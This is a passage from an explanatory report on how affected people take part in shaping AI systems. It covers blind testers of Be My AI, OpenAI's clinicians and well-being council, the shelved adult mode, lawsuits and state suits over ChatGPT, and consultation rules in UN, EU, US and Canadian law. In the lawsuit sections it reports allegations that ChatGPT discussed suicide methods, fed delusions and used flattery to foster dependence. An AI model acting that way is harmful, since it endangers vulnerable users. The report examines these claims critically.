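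Nevertheless, 59% of disabled users called the descriptions mostly accurate, compared with 52% of other users. For automatic captions, which turn speech into text, the pattern was reversed, with 50% of disabled users and 59% of others calling them mostly accurate. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That fits the diary study, but the survey measured opinions, not accuracy, and many people in the disabled group could see the images or hear the speech. The sample also skewed towards educated people, with nearly three quarters holding at least a bachelor's degree.

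These users also cared about privacy. For reading sensitive documents, 60% would prefer AI to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 17% of disabled users would still prefer it if the tool shared them with a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers process images on the user's own device and not censor descriptions without the user's consent. The second recommendation would have settled the dispute over faces in the testers' favour.

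### What kind of participation a product test is

*Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind*, by Be My Eyes' chief executive (Buckley, 2024), has a title that overstates the role of the testers, who did not direct the project. OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022, before any of them saw it. When the trial began, Be My Eyes was already planning a general release within months and a version for its corporate customers. Testers could affect the quality of the descriptions and the rules about what the app would describe, but there is no sign that they had a say in the choice of OpenAI, the release or the handling of their photographs.

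One advantage of a trial over a survey or a meeting is that nobody has to choose the questions in advance. Testers photographed whatever they needed to see, and so discovered how much descriptions of faces meant to them. But the companies decided which complaints to act on, and OpenAI published only a summary. Allegheny County gave a reason for nearly every change to its scoring tool, so its call screeners' influence is easier to trace than that of the 19,000 blind testers.

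The summary may also have left things out. OpenAI's account of the trial does not mention guidance on taking pictures, but two years later many of Garg and colleagues' respondents complained that the tools told them a photo was poor without explaining how to fix it. Better guidance was also the most common request from blind people in the foundation's survey. The foundation let 19 disability organisations help shape its questions, which may be one reason it learned more about this.

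OpenAI's account does not mention paying the testers. Be My Eyes gave them early access to a tool that would be free for all its blind users anyway. Garg and colleagues paid $20 for a ten-minute survey, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues paid $100 for two weeks of diaries and two interviews. The trial was partly what Sloane and colleagues call "participation as work", since the testers found faults that the companies would otherwise have had to pay someone to find. The testers also got use out of the tool, and unlike welfare applicants, they could leave at any time and call a volunteer instead.

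This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because neither company was obliged to listen. The testers got their way on face descriptions after complaining in public, where the press could report it, and because Be My Eyes needed their goodwill. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that companies also employ disabled people as designers and developers, who could raise such questions before a company chooses a model.

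The people in the photographs had no comparable influence. Agarwal said that OpenAI wanted a "two-way conversation with the public" and would accept it if people did not want the feature. But passers-by would seldom know that a blind person's phone had described them, and they were not part of a beta test where they could object. Illinois law required their consent, and Be My Eyes hoped to change the law.

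## Clinicians and well-being advisers at OpenAI

OpenAI consulted two groups of professionals about how ChatGPT affects its users' mental health. More than 170 clinicians advised on how the chatbot should answer people who seem suicidal, delusional or too attached to it, and OpenAI built their advice into its model. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of eight researchers and health experts, advised on broader questions. In January 2026 its members reportedly all opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI went ahead with the plan anyway, then shelved it two months later under pressure from several sides.

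OpenAI chose the members of both groups for their professional expertise. Neither group had seats reserved for teenagers, bereaved parents or people with mental illness, some of whom have taken their complaints to court.

### What the clinicians did

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which had earlier helped the company test how well AI systems handle health questions. In early September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reported that the network had more than 250 physicians, over 90 of whom had contributed to research on mental health. By late October it had nearly 300 doctors and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had contributed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

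OpenAI first mapped the kinds of harm that could arise and wrote a guide to each, which it calls a taxonomy. Each taxonomy describes the signs of a sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired answers. Outside mental health experts reviewed these definitions. The company then trained the model further and measured its answers again.

Each clinician did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many did each, so the number who helped to define a good answer may be well below 170.

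In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but replies that nothing in the sky can steal or insert thoughts. It offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model encourages them to keep up their relationships with people. That advice runs against a company's commercial interest in keeping people chatting, which is some evidence that the clinical standard mattered.

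The clinicians could influence what ChatGPT says in these conversations. OpenAI gives no sign that it asked them whether ChatGPT should hold such conversations with a 14-year-old.

### How much the answers improved

OpenAI released the updated model on 3 October 2025. On 27 October it reported that, by its estimates, answers falling short of its standard had become 65 to 80% less common in real conversations. It also published two other kinds of evidence.

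| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with the August model | Score on automated tests, August and October models | Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

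OpenAI's estimates of real use count an answer as undesired unless it fully complies with the taxonomy, so a kind and harmless reply that did not suggest professional help might count as a failure. OpenAI also does not give the rates before and after. A fall of 65% could leave 7 poor answers in 100, down from 20, or 0.7 in 100, down from 2.

The relevant conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, that is 700 and 1,500 people respectively. A detector that caught 630 of the 700 but wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would flag about 10,600 people, and only about 6% of them would be showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns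 that its estimates may change significantly.

The automated tests have a different weakness. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade the answers against the company's own policies. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and set up the grader. It also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives the old model a low starting score and may miss new faults in the updated one.

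The clinicians' ratings are the best of the three kinds of evidence because psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed the answers, more than 1,800 in all. Their figures are lower than the headline range, but the two sets of figures do not conflict because the clinicians compared the update with a different model.

### How often the clinicians agreed

Two clinicians who judged the same answer agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Coin tosses would match half the time, so the clinicians shared a standard but applied it differently in about one case in four.

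If the clinicians' disagreements are random errors, they make the improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose undesired answers actually fell from 40 in 100 to 10, and each clinician misjudges one answer in seven. Two clinicians would then agree about 76% of the time, which is within the reported range. On average, each would count 43 undesired answers before the update and 21 after, a fall of half instead of three quarters.

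Some of the disagreement is probably about what a good answer is. One psychiatrist may want a crisis line in every reply to someone who mentions death, while another may think that a person who gets the same number five times will stop confiding. More careful grading cannot resolve that difference, but the people who receive the replies could help.

### What the company's own grading leaves open

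OpenAI's results deserve some credit because all three kinds of evidence agree and the company also published unflattering figures, including the clinicians' disagreements. On a test of factual questions, the updated model gave false answers 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the August version.

But the figures cover only the text of answers, not what happened to users afterwards. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of failing to monitor systematically for harm and report it transparently. It also called the company's safety measures "meaningless public relations gestures", which goes too far if the clinicians' ratings are even roughly right. The complaint about monitoring still holds, since a drug company would have to look for harm in patients as well as check its tablets.

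Researchers outside OpenAI can also build tests with clinicians. In a study described by Fortune (2025), researchers consulted psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide and rank them by risk, from general statistics to specific questions about how to do it. They then tested which questions chatbots would answer. This kind of test is narrower than OpenAI's, but OpenAI does not control the questions or the grading.

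OpenAI later described methods for noticing risks of self-harm and harm to other people that become clear only over many messages.

### The Expert Council

OpenAI introduced its well-being council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names its eight members: David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. They included specialists in children's development, social media and digital treatments for depression, and a former paediatrician who had run a health foundation. By June 2026 OpenAI's page no longer listed Johansen or Przybylski and did not explain their absence.

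The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally. It says they helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. This is a documented change, though a small one, and OpenAI does not say how the messages would otherwise have read.

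OpenAI kept the final say over its decisions. In September it wrote that the council would advise on product, research and policy, while "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make", and it repeated this in its October announcement. Being accountable can also mean answering for the consequences of those choices, and families and state governments now want courts to make OpenAI do so.

### The council's objection to adult mode

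Within hours of the council's introduction, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world". Erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and a company whose chatbot refuses to write it makes a moral choice for them. Altman also suggested that offering erotica would increase growth and revenue.

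In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for erotica, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that minors would find ways to access it and that it could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

Better technology could resolve the objection about minors but not the one about dependence, because adults can become dependent too. OpenAI had treated dependence as a problem three months earlier, when it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment and trained the model to discourage such attachment. Erotic conversation could easily work against that training.

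OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead with adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company limited the planned feature to text, without erotic images, voice or video, and that a spokesperson called the result smut rather than pornography.

OpenAI planned to keep minors out by using AI to estimate each user's age. At one point the system misjudged about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would get through. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but more adults would then have had to prove their age.

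### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the causes.

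| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The council's objection | OpenAI said it would first research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, which was a main concern of the council | OpenAI had rejected the objection in January and kept working on the feature |
| Technical trouble | Age estimates were unreliable, and models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out | These faults explain a delay better than a plan to study attachment |
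| Staff objections | Employees warned of compulsive use and damaged relationships, and some doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission | They raised some of the same concerns as the council, so their separate effect is hard to see |
| Investors' doubts | Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside" | The account comes from two unnamed people |
| Other priorities | OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and moved resources to robotics and software agents | Erotic text would probably have needed far less computing power than video |

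The council's advice was clearly not enough by itself, since OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two more months. Technical trouble and competing priorities are enough to explain the delay in early March, but not why the company then made its decision depend on research into attachment. That suggests the argument about dependence had gained influence. Staff were also making that argument, and Android Authority attributes the decision to staff and investors without mentioning the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* includes all three groups.

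The council may have had more effect once its advice became public. The Journal's report appeared after the early March delay, while OpenAI still said that adult mode was coming, and within weeks OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. After newspapers had printed its advisers' warning about suicide, OpenAI would have had little defence if it launched erotica and a user then died. Investors worried about reputation would have seen that too. This is an inference from the order of events, and the internal debate over whether to scrap the feature, which Business Today (2026) mentions, had begun before the hold.

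OpenAI has not abandoned the idea of an adult content option for ChatGPT, which a spokesperson described as "on hold". The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in September, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), that the option still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica applied. OpenAI does not appear to have launched it by early December 2026.

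The council was at the placation level of Arnstein's ladder, like Amsterdam's Participation Council. On adult mode, OpenAI arguably only informed the council, since the company had decided before the members spoke. The clinicians had no more formal power than the council, but they were helping with something the company already wanted to do.

### Who sat on neither body

OpenAI describes the members of both groups by their degrees, positions and research. Some may have had depression or lost a relative to suicide, but the company did not appoint anyone to speak from that experience. Users in distress contributed mainly through their conversations, which OpenAI drew on to find risks. The company also mentions "user research" without saying who the users were.

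A teenager could have told the council how friends get round age checks, or whether they would stop confiding in ChatGPT if it might alert a parent. The pupils who disliked classroom alerts about their emotions had raised a similar problem with their teachers. A person with bipolar disorder could describe which replies they would have listened to during a manic episode and which would have felt insulting. Parents who had read their child's conversations after the child's death would know how the danger built up over weeks, which a clinician grading a single answer sees only in part.

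A company can hardly seat people on its council while they are suing it, and discussing suicide in detail could harm someone who has recently been ill. Minors need a parent's consent and adult support. OpenAI could still consult patient organisations, youth panels and bereaved families who have not gone to court. Clinicians know many patients and can often speak for them on treatment, but they cannot say how much privacy a 15-year-old would give up for safety.

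### Families in court

Bereaved families had little access to OpenAI's decisions, so they went public. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes an August 2025 New York Times piece in which a mother wrote that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write a suicide note. ChatGPT had not encouraged the daughter to die, but it had not alerted anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

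On 26 August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, sued OpenAI over his death in April. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and had told investors they were among the top risks to its business.

Seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued in April 2026 because the attacker had allegedly talked at length with ChatGPT about gun violence. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another mother's lawsuit over her daughter's death. People with mental illness have sued on their own behalf too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened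 his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

California's courts have brought many of the cases together in one proceeding in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 of them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15. Habib says the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his gentle character was bound to suffer. A grader might not find any single answer in such a conversation dangerous. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three of the latest suits, including Habib's, and also represents adults who allege harm to their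 mental health.

OpenAI disputes the families' allegations. A court would have to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes, which is harder to establish than whether an answer met a clinical standard. Lawsuits also begin only after someone has suffered harm, and they take years and require lawyers and money. But unlike an advisory council, a judge can compel a company to hand over records and pay damages.

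### What OpenAI changed, and when

| Date | Families and officials | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Names stronger protection for teenagers as a priority in the same week |
| September 2025 | | Promises parental controls on 2 September and releases them that month |
| October 2025 | | Updates its model on 3 October and introduces the council on 14 October |
| April 2026 | Seven Tumbler Ridge families sue | Altman apologises to the families, and the company says it has already strengthened its safeguards |
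| June 2026 | Florida sues | Says its protections lead the industry |
| August 2026 | | Launches ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue on 14 October | |

The parental controls let a parent link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notice when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI said it had begun building ways for families to use ChatGPT together earlier in 2025, and that its work on distress was already under way. This may be true, because council members had advised on the controls before the council formally existed. The Raine family's lawsuit could still have hastened the release, because OpenAI set a one-month deadline a week after the family filed. The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the advisers did, though the advisers' influence on how the controls work is better documented.

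OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17 that builds on those controls and on separate rules for how the model treats minors. This version reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI also strengthened the rules that stop the chatbot from expressing personal feelings for the user, and promised parents alerts about eating disorders. Parents still cannot read their children's conversations, which protects the children's privacy.

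OpenAI places people in this version if they give an age under 18 or if its software estimates that they are minors, so the errors that caused problems for adult mode matter here too. If the software still mistook 12% of minors for adults, 12 in every 100 teenagers who gave a false adult birthdate would miss the protections.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI can remove harmful features and chooses to leave them in for adults. The charge is too broad, because some restrictions that suit a 14-year-old would be patronising to a 40-year-old. It is stronger for simulated affection, because several of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits were adults, and the council worried about dependence in adults as well as minors.

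### The attorneys general

In early October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media published its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens. It called the product an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised safeguards did not work as described. As a campaign group, Common Sense Media has its own reasons to look for failures, but it did not write the model's rules or train the model to pass its test.

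A week later the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. The states hired the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

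This route avoids some of the obstacles that families face. A state that alleges deception can rely on what the company promised and what the product did, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can also act for children whose parents cannot afford a lawyer or do not know what their child has been typing. But an attorney general is another intermediary, with elections to win and a recent settlement with Meta to build on. The complaints also cover matters as distant as tax advice and rogue software agents. Families who want a particular change, such as an alert to a parent when a child talks about suicide, will depend on the states to ask for it.

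## Laws and standards that require consultation

OpenAI chose its own advisers and could overrule them, because it had set up both groups voluntarily. Some governments and international bodies have written consultation into rules. Four sets of rules cover AI systems or the public decisions behind them: a UN convention, the EU's AI Act, two successive US government memoranda, and a Canadian standard on AI and disability. They differ in whom an organisation must consult and how early, whether it must explain why it rejected advice, and what happens if it ignores the duty. The Canadian standard has the most demanding duties, but it is voluntary.

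### The UN disability convention

Article 4(3) of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organisations. The duty applies to laws, policies and other decisions on issues that concern disabled people. It binds the countries that have ratified the convention, including Australia, Canada and every EU member state, but not the United States, which signed it but has not ratified it. It does not bind companies, so it covers a government's formula for disability budgets but not an app such as Be My AI.

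*General comment No. 7* (2018) explains how the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert group that monitors the convention, interprets the article. Such comments are not binding law, but governments and courts often give them weight.

The committee distinguishes organisations of disabled people from organisations for them. Disabled people lead and govern an organisation of disabled people, and make up a clear majority of its members. An organisation for disabled people provides services to them or speaks on their behalf, and the committee warns that it may put its own interests first. Governments should therefore give priority to organisations that disabled people run. ENIL, a European network that campaigns for independent living, considers the comment significant partly because it clarifies which groups may call themselves organisations of disabled people.

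Suppose a ministry is designing software to allocate hours of home support. A charity that runs group homes has staff who could check the formula, but its income depends on the hours allocated. A self-advocacy group has 40 members with intellectual disabilities who would live with the result, but it has no analyst. In the committee's view, the ministry should give priority to the 40 members' opinions and pay for the support staff, easy-to-read papers and travel they need to take part. It can still ask the charity about the formula. The group's size is a harder problem, because 40 people may not be typical. The committee's remedy is for governments to fund many such groups and consult people with every kind of impairment.

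Some people, such as young children or people with advanced dementia, cannot run an organisation. The committee accepts organisations of relatives when disabled people want their families' support, but the relatives' role is to help disabled people express their own views. A mother who wants more supervised hours than her teenager does could join such an organisation, but she would be there to help the teenager express their own preference. The committee does not say who decides when a person cannot communicate whether they want a relative's support.

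Governments should consult before they approve a measure, and early enough to influence the final version. If officials think a measure does not concern disabled people, they have to prove it. This matters for scoring systems, because a fraud model for all benefit claimants would also score disabled claimants, even if it was not designed with them in mind. The committee also extends the duty to "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control", the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Elsewhere it expects governments only to give disabled people's views "due weight", which leaves the final decision with the government.

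In its comment, the committee says authorities must tell organisations of disabled people the outcome and explain, in a form they can understand, how their views were considered and the reasons for the decision. Authorities must also be open about the process. Members of Australia's NDIS co-design group, who had to ask what they could influence, could fairly have cited this requirement.

If a government ignores the duty, the committee recommends that independent bodies investigate and that organisations of disabled people have the right to sue. A court could then suspend the process, send it back to an earlier stage or cancel the decision. But each country has to create these remedies in its own law. The committee can criticise governments and hear complaints against those that have accepted its complaints procedure, but it cannot cancel their decisions. In 2018 it still saw "an important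 gap" between the convention's goals and what governments did.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations to consider and inform affected people, but not to consult them. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must list the categories of people likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for complaints. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing one at work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Under Article 9, developers must consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

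Participation appears only in the non-binding parts of the Act. Recital 96, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but create no duties, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, and lists stakeholder participation in design among the possible aims. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring most organisations that use high-risk AI to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out.

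Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The city would have had to write down that applicants could face wrongful investigations. It could have done so without meeting the Participation Council or replying to its letter.

Even the duties to assess and inform are not yet in force for these systems. The Act's formal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), originally set 2 August 2026 as the main date of application. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending it. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

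The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education, employment and access to essential services, is now 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 9, 26 and 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

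Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of that update.

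### Two American memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carries out the US president's policies on how federal agencies work. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls memoranda such as those OMB has issued on AI "intermediate instruments", tools that turn general principles into procedures agencies can follow. The AI memoranda do not cover states or counties, so neither applied to Allegheny County's screening tool.

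OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024 under the Biden administration. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which includes a rewritten version of the consultation clause.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that the clause covers | AI that is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or access to services | The same kinds of system, and also AI that affects health, safety or critical infrastructure |
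| Whom agencies must hear | They must consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and seek public feedback where appropriate | They must give end users and the public an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| When | During design, development and use, and preferably again after major changes | During design, development and use |
| Methods | Agencies must take appropriate steps, which could include hearings, surveys, user tests and contact with trade unions | OMB recommends similar steps but no longer mentions unions |
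| Effect of the feedback | It must inform decisions, and agencies should not use the AI if they conclude that it does more harm than good | It must inform decisions |
| Reply to those who gave feedback | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for individuals | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, and a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

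The most important loss is the duty to seek people out. If the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, planned a model to choose recipients for an eligibility review, the 2024 text would have required it to consult recipients or people who could speak for them. Even for fraud detection, where OMB accepted that an agency could not consult the person under investigation, it suggested that consulting a representative group might be appropriate. Under the 2025 text, the model's "end users" are the agency's own caseworkers and recipients are part of the public, so a staff survey and a form on the agency's website could be enough.

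The 2025 clause is wider in one respect, because its option to give feedback covers all high-impact systems, while the 2024 duty to consult did not apply to AI that affected only safety. Agencies must still use the feedback they receive.

The Trump administration's version also loosens the rules for pilots of limited scale and duration. If the agency's chief AI officer approves the pilot, the agency has to apply the minimum practices only where practicable. Agencies should let people opt out of a pilot when possible. The Biden administration's version exempted only tests in controlled conditions and evaluations of products an agency was considering buying. A live trial like Amsterdam's might qualify for the newer exemption. An agency could then decide that inviting feedback was not practicable, even though it could still easily abandon the system at that stage.

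If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Enforcement stays inside the government, because agencies answer to OMB and neither consultation clause gives overlooked groups a way to insist on a hearing.

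Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the first memorandum, so the duty to consult affected communities was fully in force for about four months before the second memorandum replaced the first.

### Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI

Canada's standard, CAN-ASC-6.2, concerns only disabled people. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, released it on 3 December 2025. Its *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the 17 members of the technical committee that approved the text. They included university researchers, civil servants, accessibility consultants and employees of companies such as Adobe.

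Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, chaired the committee. A second member also worked at the centre, which had prepared the draft, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The centre therefore had a good deal of influence over the starting point, though the whole committee had to approve the result.

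It is unclear how many members were disabled. Accessibility Standards Canada requires disabled people with lived experience to make up at least 30% of its technical experts, which means at least six on a committee of 17. But the published list gives only names and jobs. OCAD University's *Canada releases world's first standard* (2025) describes the members as people with lived experience of the barriers and opportunities that AI creates, which could also fit people who are not disabled.

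Few members came from organisations run by disabled people. Two worked for federations of disability organisations, the European Disability Forum and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. The Neil Squire Society, the only Canadian disability charity among the members' employers, mainly provides services, so it is closer to what the UN committee calls an organisation for disabled people. No national membership organisation of disabled Canadians appears on the list. Disabled members could still speak from their own experience, and international disability organisations and the public commented. But a person who sits on a committee as an individual expert is not accountable to anyone else.

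Accessibility Standards Canada says it pays disabled people to encourage them to take part. The committee also included payment in the standard, along with duties at every stage of an AI system's life cycle.

| Stage | What an organisation must do to comply |
|---|---|
| Planning | Announce that it intends to use AI, notify national disability organisations, and offer accessible ways to respond |
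| Assessing risk | Include disabled people whom the system may affect "as active participants in the decisions" |
| Choosing data | Involve relevant disabled people in judging whether a dataset suits each task |
| Buying | Seek feedback from disabled people or their organisations on every purchasing decision, pay them for testing, and have neutral experts check the system before the purchase is final |
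| Designing or adapting | Seek feedback on every decision, and pay disabled testers before launch |
| Running | Keep a public register of harms and disputed decisions, and agree limits on unacceptable risk with national disability organisations |

In most of the cases described earlier, organisations consulted people after choosing the system. The duty to plan and buy with disabled people addresses this weakness. The organisation must also stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria until it has fixed the problem.

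The standard is less clear about who decides. It requires organisations to include disabled people in "governance and decision-making", but other clauses require them only to solicit input and encourage involvement. It recommends seats for disabled people on boards and advisory committees but doesn't require them. An organisation could therefore comply with many of the clauses by collecting comments, and then make the decision itself. It must reply to feedback and complaints, give a timetable and allow people to contest the remedy it proposes, but no clause expressly requires it to explain why it rejected advice on a design.

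The committee argues that better data cannot always make a model fair to disabled people. It calls the remaining problem statistical discrimination, which happens when a rule that suits most people fails for someone far from the average. Suppose an employer's model learns from 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom were slow to finish an online test. Of those 100, 85 later did the job badly and 15 did it well, including 10 who used eye-tracking keyboards. A rule that rejects everyone who is slow is right about 85 of the 100, so a model trained to be accurate will tend to keep it, although it is wrong about every eye-tracking user. The data already includes these users in their true proportion, so a more representative sample would not fix the problem.

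The model could learn the exception if the employer added a variable for the type of keyboard and had enough examples, but many disabilities are too rare to provide even ten. The employer would also have to ask applicants about something that reveals a disability. The committee therefore requires organisations to obtain disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions and to offer an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person who knows about disability. A disabled applicant could then refuse the system without losing the service, which welfare claimants in Amsterdam and families in Allegheny County could not do.

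An annex applies the committee's reasoning to a dataset of faces from 100,000 people, more than 90% of whom have no disabilities. An airline could use it to help staff check passports, as long as a person could identify passengers on the spot without delay, but nobody should use it to control a door that people cannot open any other way.

The standard uses "shall" throughout, but it binds only those who choose to comply. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it, and neither can any other Canadian authority, according to *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could lead to binding rules. A government department or a bank could also require its suppliers to follow the standard by writing it into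 their contracts. Unlike Europe's harmonised standards, it creates no presumption that a company that follows it has met its legal duties. Organisations do not have to report whether they use it, so its uptake will be hard to measure.

### Effects on particular systems

None of the four sets of rules includes an example of an AI system that was changed because of a duty to consult. Most have had little time to bring about such a change. The first American duty was short-lived, the European rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the Canadian standard is a year old. The UN convention has been in force since 2008, but it covers public decisions in general, so its effect on a particular system is hard to isolate.

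American agencies may eventually provide evidence. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use of AI individually. But a report that an agency invited feedback would not show whether the feedback changed anything. To show that, the agency would have to record what people asked for and what it did in response, which neither memorandum requires.

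A duty outside these four has a better record. Federal regulations require the American transplant network to invite comments on its proposed policies and take them into account. This formal stage led mostly to technical changes in the kidney formula, but they show that a legal duty to consult can affect a formula.

### The paperwork objection

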